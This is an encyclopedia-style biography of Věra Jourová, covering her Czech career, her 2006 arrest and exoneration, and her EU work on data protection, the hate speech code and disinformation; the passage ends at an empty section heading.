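# Věra Jourová: Czech minister, EU Justice Commissioner and Vice-President for Values and Transparency

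## From Třebíč town hall to Czech minister

Věra Jourová (born 18 August 1964) is a Czech politician and lawyer who spent ten years in the European Commission. She was Commissioner for Justice, Consumers and Gender Equality from November 2014 to November 2019, then Vice-President for Values and Transparency until the end of November 2024. Before joining the Commission, she was Czech Minister for Regional Development for most of 2014 and a member of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Czech parliament, for about a year. As a commissioner she became known for her work on personal data, hate speech and disinformation online, although she had previously specialised in subsidies.

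The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Each member state nominates one commissioner. The Commission's president gives each nominee a portfolio, the set of policy areas they will run, and the European Parliament then votes on the whole team. Commissioners are supposed to act for the EU, not for the government that nominated them, but governments still bargain hard over portfolios because some come with far more money and power than others.

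Jourová's first career was in EU funds, the EU budget money for regional development. She worked on them for a region, for a ministry and as a private consultant before taking charge of them as minister. A government agrees a strategy with the Commission for a budget period of several years, and national programmes then choose projects and pay out the money. The Commission can suspend payments if it finds faults in how a country runs a programme, and a country loses any money it does not use in time. Officials in this system have influence over very large sums and are under constant pressure to spend them.

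### Town, region and ministry

Jourová had trouble getting into university at all. In a 2021 interview with Mark Porter, published as *Cometh the hour, cometh the woman*, she said that the communist regime had blacklisted her family because her father would not keep quiet, and that Charles University in Prague admitted her only after marriage had given her a new surname. She started in 1986 and took a master's degree in the theory of culture in 1991, by which time she had two children. (Porter calls it a degree in philosophy, an easy slip, since the Czech name of the arts faculty is literally "philosophical faculty".)

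Jourová's first job was in Třebíč, the Moravian town where she was born. She became deputy director of its civic cultural centre in 1991 and worked on merging the town's cultural facilities into one body, according to the CV in the Czech Government's *The Czech Republic's candidate for membership of the European Commission* (2014). From 1995 to 2000 she was secretary and spokesperson of the municipal office. The secretary of a Czech town hall is its senior permanent official and manages the staff under the mayor, so the post was more administrative than political. In 2000 she moved to a consultancy, DHV ČR, where she first worked on EU fund projects.

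A year later she took over the regional development department of the Vysočina Region, which includes Třebíč. The Czech Republic had only just set up self-governing regions and was preparing to join the EU, which it did in May 2004. Her department handled development and investment projects and had to prepare the region to receive EU money.

In 2003 she went to Prague as deputy minister for regional development. She headed the ministry's European Integration Section, which had four departments and about 200 employees, and led the Czech team that negotiated over EU funds with the Commission and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. The staff figure comes from *Czech Commissioner-designate* (2014), a Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs profile written to recommend her to Brussels. Because of that purpose, its praise of her morals and its description of her as the country's most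 popular politician are less reliable than its account of her posts, which largely matches the dated career list on the European Commission's archived page *Věra Jourová*.

### The Budišov case

Jourová left the ministry in the first half of 2006. Police arrested her at Prague airport that October, shortly after she landed, and charged her with corruption, Radio Prague reported at the time. They suspected her of taking two million crowns, about €70,000, from the mayor of Budišov, a small town near Třebíč, in return for securing an EU grant to renovate Budišov's chateau.

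The charge against her was part of a larger case. Two days earlier the anti-corruption police had arrested the mayor, an employee of the Agriculture Ministry and a former head of the prime minister's office. According to Radio Prague's *Former head of PM's office arrested in corruption case*, the men allegedly planned to overstate the cost of the renovation by some 30 million crowns, to almost 70 million, and share the difference. Petr Gandalovič, the minister for regional development by then, said the police had uncovered the scheme before any money changed hands. His ministry froze every project that drew on the EU's structural funds, its main funds for regional development.

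The affair became political because local and Senate elections were less than two weeks away. Jourová and two of the three men had ties to the Social Democrats, who had lost the general election in June, and Gandalovič belonged to their main rivals, the Civic Democrats.

A Prague district court sent Jourová to pre-trial detention, Radio Prague reported in *Former deputy minister remanded in custody*. She spent about a month there, or 33 days according to Times.si, a website hostile to her. The three men remained in custody when she was released, according to Radio Prague's *Deputy local development minister released from custody*.

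Her prosecution ended at the investigation stage in the summer of 2008. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a ruling found that she had committed no crime and that prosecuting her had been illegal. Porter adds that the police themselves came forward to say that the bribery had never happened. The ministry also presents the arrest as punishment for her refusal to cooperate with politicians and possibly corrupt officials. Jourová similarly told Porter that "bad folk" had tried to get at the grant money she controlled. This explanation rests on her own side's word, and the finding that she took no bribe does not establish that anybody set out to frame her.

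She sued the state, and accounts of what she won differ:

| Source | Outcome reported |
|---|---|
| Radio Prague | 2.7 million crowns for loss of trust and loss of profit |
| Times.si | 3.5 million crowns, out of 8.5 million claimed |
| Porter | €140,000 |
| Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Damages awarded, but the Constitutional Court held her other claims to be out of time |

Most of this can be reconciled. Porter's sum comes to roughly 3.5 million crowns at the exchange rate of 2021, the year of the interview, which agrees with the figure from Times.si. The Constitutional Court's decision on the time limit would explain why she received much less than she had asked for. Radio Prague's *Regional development minister wins compensation claim*, a report from her months as minister, gives a lower figure of 2.7 million. Interest or a further award might account for the difference, though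 none of these accounts explains it. She evidently won part of her claim, worth between 2.7 and 3.5 million crowns, and lost the rest.

Jourová told Porter that she lost 13 kilograms in jail and decided there to study law so that she could defend herself and others. She completed the degree at Charles University in 2012, aged about 48, and worked as a trainee solicitor at a law firm until 2013. Samuel Stolton's *The woman in Orbán's crosshairs* also describes the detention as formative for her later politics. By 2014 the Czech government was presenting it as a qualification, and the foreign ministry told Brussels in its profile of her that personal experience had taught her the value of a defendant's procedural rights.

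From 2006 to 2013 Jourová was managing director of a small firm, Primavera Consulting, and advised on EU funds in the Czech Republic, the Western Balkans, Romania and several former Soviet states. Much of her work was examining how the public bodies that distribute the money had organised their procedures, how many people each task needed, and where the system was failing. Despite a criminal charge against her over EU funds, her clients included regional authorities, the United Nations Development Programme and the European Commission.

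### From the Social Democrats to ANO

Jourová changed parties several times before she reached the government. She won a seat on Třebíč's municipal council for the Social Democrats in 2002 and joined the party in 2003, the year she became deputy minister. She gave up her membership on 5 June 2006, after leaving the post. Jiří Paroubek, the former Social Democratic prime minister, said after her arrest that she had used the party as a "lift" for her career. Her membership and her job did begin and end in the same years, which gives his remark some support. But Paroubek had good reason to distance his party from someone the police had just arrested. Jourová had also run a regional development department before she ran a section of the ministry, so party membership was not her only qualification.

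In 2009 she stood unsuccessfully for the European Parliament as an independent on the ticket of the European Democratic Party, a small pro-European party. In 2010, by then a member of that party, she stood for the Chamber of Deputies on the Christian Democrats' ticket and lost again.

She returned to politics through ANO, the movement founded by Andrej Babiš, a Slovak-born billionaire businessman. Its name means "yes" in Czech and is also the Czech acronym for "Action of Dissatisfied Citizens". The foreign ministry's profile dates her involvement from 2012, as chief manager and a contributor to the programme, while Radio Prague's *Minister Věra Jourová nominated for Czech EU commissioner* gives 2013 as the year she joined. Most likely she was already working for the movement in 2012 and became a public figure in it in March 2013, when ANO elected her first vice-chair. In the early parliamentary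 elections that October, she led its campaign in Vysočina and won a seat. She stayed in ANO until 2024.

ANO came second in those elections and formed a government with the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. Jourová had by then run for office for all three coalition parties, and in 2014 Agence Europe still attributed Social Democratic leanings to her in *High expectations of unknown Vera Jourova*. Her changes of party can be seen as opportunism or as the ordinary path of a technical expert who needed a party to get anything done. Either way, they made her easier for the other two parties to accept than most of Babiš's people would have been.

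### Minister for Regional Development

Jourová took over her old ministry in late January 2014, under the Social Democratic prime minister Bohuslav Sobotka, and left it in early October. A little over eight months is a short time to change a system that runs on seven-year budget periods, and her record has to be read with that in mind.

Her largest task was the Partnership Agreement, in which a member state and the Commission settle what the country will do with its EU funds. The Czech agreement for 2014–2020 covered more than €20 billion. EU governments divide the money among countries when they set the EU's long-term budget, so Jourová's job was to negotiate how the Czech share would be spent. Programmes cannot start without an agreed plan, and a late start makes it harder to use the money before the deadline. Jourová knew her subject better than most incoming ministers, because she had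 sat on the Czech side of such talks a decade earlier and had since advised other countries on EU funds.

The foreign ministry also credits her with a "crucial role" in the adoption of the Civil Service Act. Such a law sets the terms on which ministries appoint and dismiss officials, which gives those officials some protection when governments change. The Commission had been criticising the Czechs for not having one, and it had a practical reason, since programmes that last for years need staff who stay. It is hard to judge Jourová's part in the act from a profile that her own government wrote to promote her. The same is true of the six pieces of legislation the profile says she prepared, on tourism, public procurement and other matters.

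When Jourová took office, the Czech Republic was spending its EU subsidies too slowly, and she promised to do better. As she left, she told journalists that the ministry had cut the shortfall for 2014 by 3 billion crowns, according to Radio Prague's *Outgoing regional development minister reports progress in drawing of EU subsidies* (2014). The country would still lose just under 20 billion crowns that year, roughly €700 million. These figures imply that she reduced an expected loss of about 23 billion crowns by about an eighth. The total loss for the period from 2007 was likely to reach some 60 billion crowns.

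Most of that failure was not hers. Slow programmes and unspent allocations had built up under her predecessors, and no minister could have fixed them between January and October. The foreign ministry's claim that she "helped improve" the use of EU funds is true only in that the loss became somewhat smaller. The ministry also says she helped reduce the number of suspended programmes, but gives no numbers. As minister, she was a competent specialist who completed the plan for the next round of funding but only slightly reduced the losses from the last one.

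### The coalition bargain of July 2014

Governments had to name their candidates for the new Commission in the summer of 2014. The three Czech coalition parties disagreed for about two months, each backing its own nominee. Those considered included a former European commissioner, a former finance minister and a member of the European Parliament. On 21 July the party leaders agreed on Jourová, and the government approved her the same day. Sobotka noted that the Czech Republic was the fourteenth of the 28 member states to announce a candidate.

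Sobotka chose Jourová mainly because he expected a female candidate to improve the country's chances of an influential portfolio. He said so openly to reporters after consulting Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's incoming president, according to Radio Prague. The outgoing Commission had nine women, and the European Parliament might refuse to approve a new one with fewer. Juncker therefore needed female candidates and could reward the governments that supplied them. Any sufficiently senior woman would have met this need, but Jourová was the obvious choice once the coalition had accepted Sobotka's argument, because she was a serving minister and knew the Commission from years of negotiation and consulting.

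In exchange for the commissioner's post, ANO agreed to support some of the Social Democrats' priorities, including a higher minimum wage and better pay for social workers. Jourová said that a commissioner must be impartial and set national interests aside. She added that, outside her working hours, she would like to coordinate Czechs working in the EU institutions in promoting Czech interests.

Sobotka had named regional development, transport, industry and the digital economy as his priorities, and Jourová hoped for regional development, the one field in which she could claim real expertise. Juncker instead gave her justice, consumers and gender equality, and she took up the post in November 2014 after a hearing in the European Parliament. She had earned her law degree two years earlier, had previously spent a month in custody, and had no background in regulating technology companies.

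## Justice Commissioner: personal data and illegal hate speech, 2014–2019

The justice portfolio disappointed many people in Prague. Petr Fiala, the leader of the opposition Civic Democrats, called it "very weak", according to Radio Prague's *Jourová approved for European commissioner post*. The prime minister disagreed, pointing out in *Statement by Prime Minister Bohuslav Sobotka on the nomination of Věra Jourová* that her brief would be wider than that of her predecessor, Viviane Reding, because it included more of consumer protection. Sobotka was right that the portfolio was important, although personal data turned out to be the most important part of it.

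### The hearing of October 2014

The European Parliament's legal affairs, civil liberties, consumer protection and women's rights committees questioned Jourová on 1 October 2014. She said she wanted to complete the reform of EU data protection law within six months of taking office. Members also pressed her on Safe Harbour, an arrangement from 2000 that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Inside Privacy (2014) reported that she had "strong doubts" about it but would not suspend it yet. She thought it irresponsible to scrap the scheme before the EU had a better one, according to *EU nominee for justice chief voices 'strong doubts' about US data deal* (Franklin, 2014).

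The committees found Jourová competent but not precise enough, according to Agence Europe's *Vera Jourova asked to clarify a few points* (2014). The Green MEP Heidi Hautala gave her five out of ten in Greens/EFA's *Justice, Consumers and Gender Equality* (2014), but also thought the portfolio was too broad for anyone to handle well.

The next day Parliament's president sent Juncker 32 further questions for her, to be answered by nine o'clock on Sunday evening. In the letter from Martin Schulz (2014), the civil liberties committee asked how she would keep member states from weakening existing data protection, and who would lead on the subject, since at least four commissioners would be involved. Its hardest question was why she needed another evaluation of Safe Harbour before deciding whether to repeal it, when the Commission had itself listed 13 deficiencies in the scheme.

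She answered in writing that suspension was "an option on the table" if talks with Washington failed. She had some reason for caution, since Fioretti (2014), in *EU Commission nominee moves to reassure lawmakers over U.S. snooping*, counted 3,246 certified companies, including Google and Facebook, and the other legal routes for sending data were much more onerous. The committees approved her on 7 October without a second hearing. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Parliament's main centre-left group, still found her "quite vague" on data protection in their statement *Green light for Jourová but she has to deliver on her promises*.

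### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since May 2018, replaced a 1995 directive. Each member state had written that directive into its own law, so a company active in ten countries dealt with ten versions of the rules. A regulation applies directly in every member state.

A user can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds on them, demand corrections, take the data to another service and, in some circumstances, require the company to delete it. If a company relies on consent, the user must give that consent by a clear act, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Some of these rights existed before 2018, but companies had less reason to respect them.

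For companies, the main change was the size of the possible fines. National data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies need a legal ground for each use of personal data and must report most data breaches to the national authority within 72 hours. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they offer services to people inside it.

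Jourová inherited the reform from Reding, who proposed it in January 2012 and was already promoting it as a "global gold standard" in EU Reporter (2014). Parliament approved its version in March 2014, eight months before Jourová took office. The member states had not yet agreed on theirs, and The Register's *New EU data chief* (2014) named as a likely obstacle the "one-stop shop", under which a company answers mainly to the authority of the country where it is based. The governments settled their position in June 2015, and their negotiators reached a deal with Parliament's that December, more than seven months after Jourová's target.

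In negotiations over EU laws, the Commission drafts and brokers, while Parliament and the national governments decide. Jourová therefore helped close a deal on the GDPR that others had prepared, and then worked to put it into effect. Putting it into effect was a considerable task. In January 2018, four months before the GDPR applied, she complained that only Germany and Austria had adopted the necessary national legislation. *Time* magazine cited the GDPR when it named her one of the 100 most influential people of 2019. Porter describes her role more exactly, writing that she "helped to pass and implement" it.

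In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws to reduce companies' costs. The savings would reach €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition would leave some data outside the law. The member states still have to negotiate with Parliament.

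### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

EU law allows companies to send personal data to a country outside the EU if the Commission has found that the country protects such data adequately. The United States as a whole did not meet this standard, so under Safe Harbour individual US companies certified that they did.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, then complained to the Irish data protection authority that his data was not safe from US intelligence services. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015) sets out its reasons:

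- The Commission had examined the scheme but never established that US law gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.
- Safe Harbour bound only the companies that joined it. US authorities stood outside it, and companies had to disregard its rules whenever these conflicted with national security.
- General access by the authorities to the content of people's communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and Europeans had no legal remedy.
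- The Commission had no power to restrict national data protection authorities, which must be free to investigate complaints.

The judges supported their analysis with two documents that the Commission had published in 2013, one of them a study of Safe Harbour's faults. This vindicated the MEPs who, a year before the ruling, had asked Jourová why she needed another evaluation.

Jourová told Parliament that "business as usual" was not an option, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Nicolas Schmit speaks to the European Parliament* (2015). National data protection authorities gave the Commission until the end of January 2016 to find a solution. Jourová called access by public authorities "the biggest challenge in the judgment" in *Commissioner Jourová's remarks on Safe Harbour EU Court of Justice judgement* (2015).

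The EU and the US announced Privacy Shield on 2 February 2016. Companies would still certify themselves, but the US Department of Commerce would check them more closely and Europeans could take unresolved complaints to arbitration. According to the European Commission's *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2016), the US had given its first written commitments on access to data for surveillance. An ombudsperson would handle complaints about the intelligence services, and officials from both sides would review the arrangement every year.

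Schrems called Privacy Shield "ten layers of lipstick on a pig". In Morning Consult's *Man Who Spurred Privacy Shield Not Happy With Final Product* (2016), he pointed to a letter from a US intelligence lawyer which said the government could use data collected in bulk for six purposes. In his view, this confirmed the practice the court had condemned. The national data protection authorities also found that the draft fell short of "essentially equivalent" protection, according to the World Data Protection Report (2016). Giovanni Buttarelli, the EU's data protection supervisor, said it was "not robust enough to withstand future legal scrutiny", as Fortune (2016) reported, and he doubted the ombudsperson's independence.

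These opinions concerned a draft. The Commission obtained further assurances from Washington before adopting the final text on 12 July, but doubts remained. Four member states abstained in the vote, and France and Germany said they would "give it a chance" (Ermert, *Privacy Shield May Not Be “Schrems-Proof”, But Passage Approved*, 2016). The Dutch liberal MEP Sophie in 't Veld told Jourová she feared the deal was not "Schrems-proof". Others noted that the ombudsperson was a senior State Department official and that the limits on surveillance rested on a presidential directive. Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the GDPR, called the decision a "blank cheque" (Greens/EFA, *EU-US Privacy Shield*, 2016).

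Jourová said the EU-US Privacy Shield had "the highest standards to protect Europeans' personal data", according to SCL's *EU-US Privacy Shield Adopted*. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down on 16 July 2020. Its main objections, given in the court's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), were close to those of 2016. US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, Europeans could not enforce their rights in US courts, and the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services.

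By then Jourová was a vice-president and Didier Reynders had taken over the justice portfolio. *EU-US Data Transfers* (Wahl, 2020) reports that Jourová stressed that data could still flow under other legal tools. The judges had upheld standard contractual clauses, which are model terms that a European company and the recipient of its data both sign. But a company using these clauses has to check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to honour them, and US surveillance law was the original problem.

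Only Congress could change that law, so in practice Jourová had to choose in 2016 between an imperfect deal and leaving thousands of companies without their usual legal basis. Privacy Shield gave them a legal basis for four years. That is a reasonable case for signing it, but she presented it to the public as far more secure than most specialists thought.

A third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, is still in force and has more than 3,700 participants, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises under the framework. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the EU must now withdraw its approval, because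 EU law requires an independent regulator. EU and US officials disagree with noyb. A French member of parliament's challenge to the framework is before the Court of Justice, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting another in August.

### The hate speech code

Illegal hate speech is public incitement to violence or hatred against a protected group, and EU states must treat it as a crime. A 2008 EU decision covers groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Many national laws also cover other grounds, such as sexual orientation. Insulting or offensive speech can be legal, and the line between legal and illegal speech varies by country.

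After the refugee crisis of 2015 and the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, Jourová wanted platforms to deal with illegal hate speech faster. She chose a voluntary code over a new law. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed it on 31 May 2016, and others, including Snapchat and TikTok, joined later.

The procedure starts when a user or an organisation reports a post. The company checks it against its own rules first and, where necessary, against national law. Companies promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove the post or block access to it if it broke the rules. To test them, the Commission had outside groups, mostly anti-racism charities, spend several weeks reporting posts they believed to be illegal. The groups recorded how quickly each company reacted and what it did. The code had no penalties, so pressure on the companies came mainly from the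 published results and from Jourová's warnings that she might propose a law if the companies did not improve.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

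The companies clearly became faster and removed more while Jourová was justice commissioner, but part of that improvement had been lost by 2022. The figures are not fully comparable between rounds, because the mix of companies, countries and reporting groups changed. They also cover only the posts that the groups chose to report, so they don't show how much illegal hate speech remained online or how many lawful posts the companies took down. A removal rate of 100% would not have been a good result, since the groups could be wrong about the law and no court checked their judgement.

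European Digital Rights and Access Now, two online civil liberties groups, walked out of talks with the Commission on the day the hate speech code was launched. They argued that the code put companies' terms of service ahead of the law and left private firms to decide what people could say. Users whose posts were removed under those terms could not appeal to a judge, and companies that wanted good results had an incentive to delete doubtful posts.

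Jourová replied that the code created no new offences and dealt only with speech that was already criminal. The results partly support her. In the round published in February 2019, companies removed about 86% of reported posts that called for murder or violence but only 59% of those that used defamatory words or images about a group, so they were not simply deleting every post reported to them. Her reply still does not fully answer the objection. The code was meant to remove illegal speech, but the companies first checked posts against their own rules, which also ban a good deal of legal speech.

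In January 2025, shortly after she left Brussels, the Commission brought a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets binding duties for online platforms. Signing remains voluntary, but the largest platforms must have independent auditors check whether they keep the commitments they make under the code. The companies now aim to review at least two-thirds of the test reports within 24 hours, a lower share than they achieved between 2018 and 2021.

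### Her other files

Jourová's 2018 consumer package, the "New Deal for Consumers", led to higher fines for companies that break consumer law in several countries and, in 2020, to a law that lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups of people. She also oversaw the creation of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, a subject she knew well from her earlier career. Some governments refused to take part, so 20 member states went ahead without them in 2017, and the office started work in 2021. She achieved less on gender equality by 2019. The EU signed the Istanbul Convention on violence against women in 2017 but did not ratify it until 2023. National governments blocked the proposal for more women on company boards throughout her term, and it became law only in 2022.

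### Cambridge Analytica and Facebook

In March 2018 *The Observer* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app. About 300,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect information about their friends. The app's developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which later worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

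Jourová wrote to Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, to ask how many Europeans were affected and whether the same thing could happen again. Facebook replied that up to 2.7 million people in the EU could have been affected. It is doubtful that the data changed many votes. But the affair gave her an easily understood argument for the GDPR two months before the law applied: a company could collect data for a quiz, and somebody else could use it to target voters.

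The Facebook case also showed how weak the old penalties were. The British data protection authority fined the company £500,000, the maximum under the law in force at the time of the breach. The maximum under the GDPR, 4% of annual turnover, would have been about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 turnover.

Jourová also used her consumer protection powers against Facebook. In September 2018 she said she was losing patience with the company because its terms of service still did not tell users plainly how it made money from their data, and she threatened it with sanctions by national authorities. By then she had closed her own account, which she called a "channel of dirt" because of the abuse she received there. Facebook agreed to rewrite its terms in April 2019.

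That same September, ahead of the May 2019 European elections, the Commission issued guidance on how parties and their contractors must handle voters' data. It also proposed fines for European political parties that tried to influence the elections by breaking data protection law, and the fines became law in March 2019. They apply only to Europe-wide alliances of parties, although national parties run most of the campaigning.

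## Vice-President: disinformation, platforms and media freedom, 2019–2024

Andrej Babiš, by then Czech prime minister, nominated Jourová for a second term in the summer of 2019. He told reporters that she had been "very successful", although not every country in the region liked her. According to Malcolm's *Vera Jourova Nominated For 2nd Term In European Commission*, both hoped for an economic or digital portfolio. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, made her Vice-President for Values and Transparency instead.

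The new Commission president asked Jourová in her *Mission letter* (von der Leyen, 2019) to lead the EU's efforts to protect elections and democracy from outside interference. Jourová was to coordinate work on the rule of law with Didier Reynders, the new justice commissioner. Her duties, as listed by the European Commission, also included monitoring the disinformation code, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms and advertisers, "with regulatory intervention if necessary".

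Jourová's new title did not give her authority over a directorate-general, one of the Commission's permanent departments. Among the vice-presidents, only the three executive vice-presidents had that authority. Jourová coordinated the work of other commissioners with help from the president's staff.

### Why disinformation needed a different approach

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive or for gain, and that may cause public harm. The same content is misinformation when shared in good faith. Much disinformation is legal, which made it harder for Jourová to deal with than the illegal hate speech of her first term.

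A post that calls for people to burn down a hostel for Syrian refugees is illegal hate speech. A judge can compare its words with the criminal code and order the platform to remove it.

Suppose a network of fake accounts spreads the claim that 5G masts transmit the coronavirus, one of the stories Jourová complained of in 2020. The claim is false, but in most countries it is not a crime to believe or repeat it, and many people who share it think it is true. It makes more sense to close the fake accounts, cut off their advertising income, stop recommending the posts and show users what fact-checkers have found than to order the posts removed. A removal order would require a public authority to rule on what is true, and the network could still post the next story.

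In a 2020 interview with DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, Jourová said hate speech had been easier to deal with than disinformation because whatever was illegal offline should be illegal online. Disinformation, she said, might be "immoral, but it's not illegal".

### From voluntary promises to legal backing

Platforms and advertisers had agreed on the first disinformation code in September 2018, when Mariya Gabriel was the digital commissioner. It contained 21 commitments in five areas, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europe and Disinformation*. Companies promised, among other things, to close fake accounts, make political advertising more transparent and stop disinformation sites from earning money from advertisements. The Commission warned that it might propose a law if they failed.

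The pandemic was the first large test. Jourová met the platforms on 3 March 2020, and they agreed to direct users to health authorities and remove advertisements for fake medicines. In June the Commission publicly accused Russia and China of running disinformation campaigns and asked the platforms for monthly reports. Twitter reported that it had challenged more than 3.4 million suspicious accounts targeting discussions of the virus.

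Such figures are a poor measure of results, because nobody outside Twitter could tell how many of those accounts were fake or how many fake accounts it had missed. The Commission reached a similar conclusion about the code as a whole that September. *Disinformation* (2020), published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, lists the faults the Commission found. The code had no indicators for measuring success, its terms and commitments were imprecise, and researchers could not get the data they needed to check the companies' claims. Cooperation with researchers was patchy, and too few advertising firms took part. Jourová said it was time "to go beyond self-regulatory measures". National media regulators had already suggested that the code might need to be backed by law, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *Disinformation*.

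Jourová set out her plan in December 2020. The European Commission's *On the European democracy action plan* (2020) covers elections, independent media and disinformation. It proposes that companies write a stricter code on disinformation, following the Commission's guidance, and that the Digital Services Act (DSA) give that code legal weight. The Commission proposed the DSA twelve days later.

The strengthened code followed in June 2022 with 34 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. According to the European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022), they undertook to:

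- keep advertising revenue away from those who spread disinformation;
- act against fake accounts, bots and malicious deepfakes;
- label political advertisements and show who paid for them;
- extend fact-checking to every EU country and language, and pay fact-checkers fairly;
- give researchers better access to data;
- report regularly on what they had done.

The DSA obliges platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. It does not ban disinformation. Following the code is one way for platforms to show that they meet these obligations. A platform may refuse to join, but the Commission can take an unexplained refusal into account when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

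The action plan also led to a law on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. Advertisements must state who paid for them, and advertisers may use personal data to target voters online only with their explicit consent. Jourová had told DFRLab that microtargeting was acceptable for selling products but not for selling politicians. Google and Meta responded to the law by ending political advertising in the EU. This removed the targeting but also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters.

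### Jourová, Breton and Vestager

Three commissioners spoke for the EU on platforms, and the press often confused their roles. Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president for digital policy, oversaw the DSA proposal, as Marketplace notes. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, controlled the department that drafted the law and later enforced it. Jourová was responsible for the democracy action plan and was the Commission's main contact for the signatories of the disinformation code.

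The DSA was mainly the work of the other two, though Jourová argued for it in public and made the disinformation code part of its design. TVP World gives her too much credit in calling her a "key architect" of the law. The overlap also caused friction, and a Brussels insider quoted by Porter called the contest over disinformation "The Game of Thrones of the European Commission".

Jourová took over some of Vestager's digital duties for a few months in late 2023, while Vestager was on leave. At the time, MLex described her as responsible for enforcing the DSA. But Breton and his department remained in place, and he sent the platforms public warnings after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

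### Twitter leaves the code

Twitter withdrew from the disinformation code on 26 May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Jourová responded on 5 June at a meeting with the remaining signatories, where she also asked for labels on AI-generated content. According to Mangin's *Věra Jourová believes Twitter made a mistake by leaving EU Code*, she called the withdrawal a mistake, said that Twitter had "chosen confrontation" and said that its compliance with EU law would receive "vigorous and urgent" scrutiny. Breton pointed out in a post, summarised by eucrim, that the DSA would bind Twitter from 25 August whether or not it belonged to the code.

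In September 2023 the signatories published the first comparison of disinformation across platforms, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation* (TrustLab, 2023). Meta, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn had commissioned it from TrustLab, a company that monitors online content. Analysts in Poland, Slovakia and Spain made search terms from false claims that fact-checkers had already examined. They opened new accounts on six platforms, entered the terms and collected up to five posts for each one. They did this three times over six weeks and judged which of the 6,155 posts contained false or misleading content.

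| Platform | All three countries | Poland | Slovakia | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (X) | 42.8% | 48.6% | 43.6% | 36.7% |
| Facebook | 31.3% | 30.6% | 50.2% | 18.8% |
| Instagram | 24.0% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 22.8% |
| TikTok | 19.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 26.6% |
| LinkedIn | 9.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| YouTube | 8.2% | 12.8% | 4.2% | 7.6% |

Jourová told journalists that X, formerly Twitter, had the "largest ratio of mis/disinformation posts" and that Musk was not "off the hook". DW reported this as X being the biggest source of fake news, which the figures do not support. They measure the share of false posts in search results for topics already known to attract falsehoods, so a small platform can have a high share while carrying little disinformation in total. They also do not show how much disinformation an ordinary user sees.

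The comparison is still useful because TrustLab treated every platform in the same way and X came first in all three rounds. But in Slovakia, days before a parliamentary election, Facebook had a higher share than X. TrustLab also found that false posts on X drew almost twice as many reactions, comments and shares as the other posts in the sample, mainly because of Spain. Four of X's competitors had paid for the work, which doesn't make the results wrong but is a good reason for someone else to repeat it.

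### The code and the DSA in 2026

The disinformation code became a formal code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025, seven months after Jourová left office. As with the hate speech code, large platforms that sign it now face independent audits, but joining remains voluntary, and X has stayed out. Google, one of the most important signatories, reduced its commitments around the same time by refusing those on fact-checking.

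The Commission has been slow to enforce the DSA. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the law, in December 2025. X had sold blue "verified" badges without properly verifying the buyers, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned what users had written. A separate part of the case, on illegal content and the manipulation of information, remained open, and in January 2026 the Commission extended it to the systems that choose which posts users see.

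### The free-speech objection

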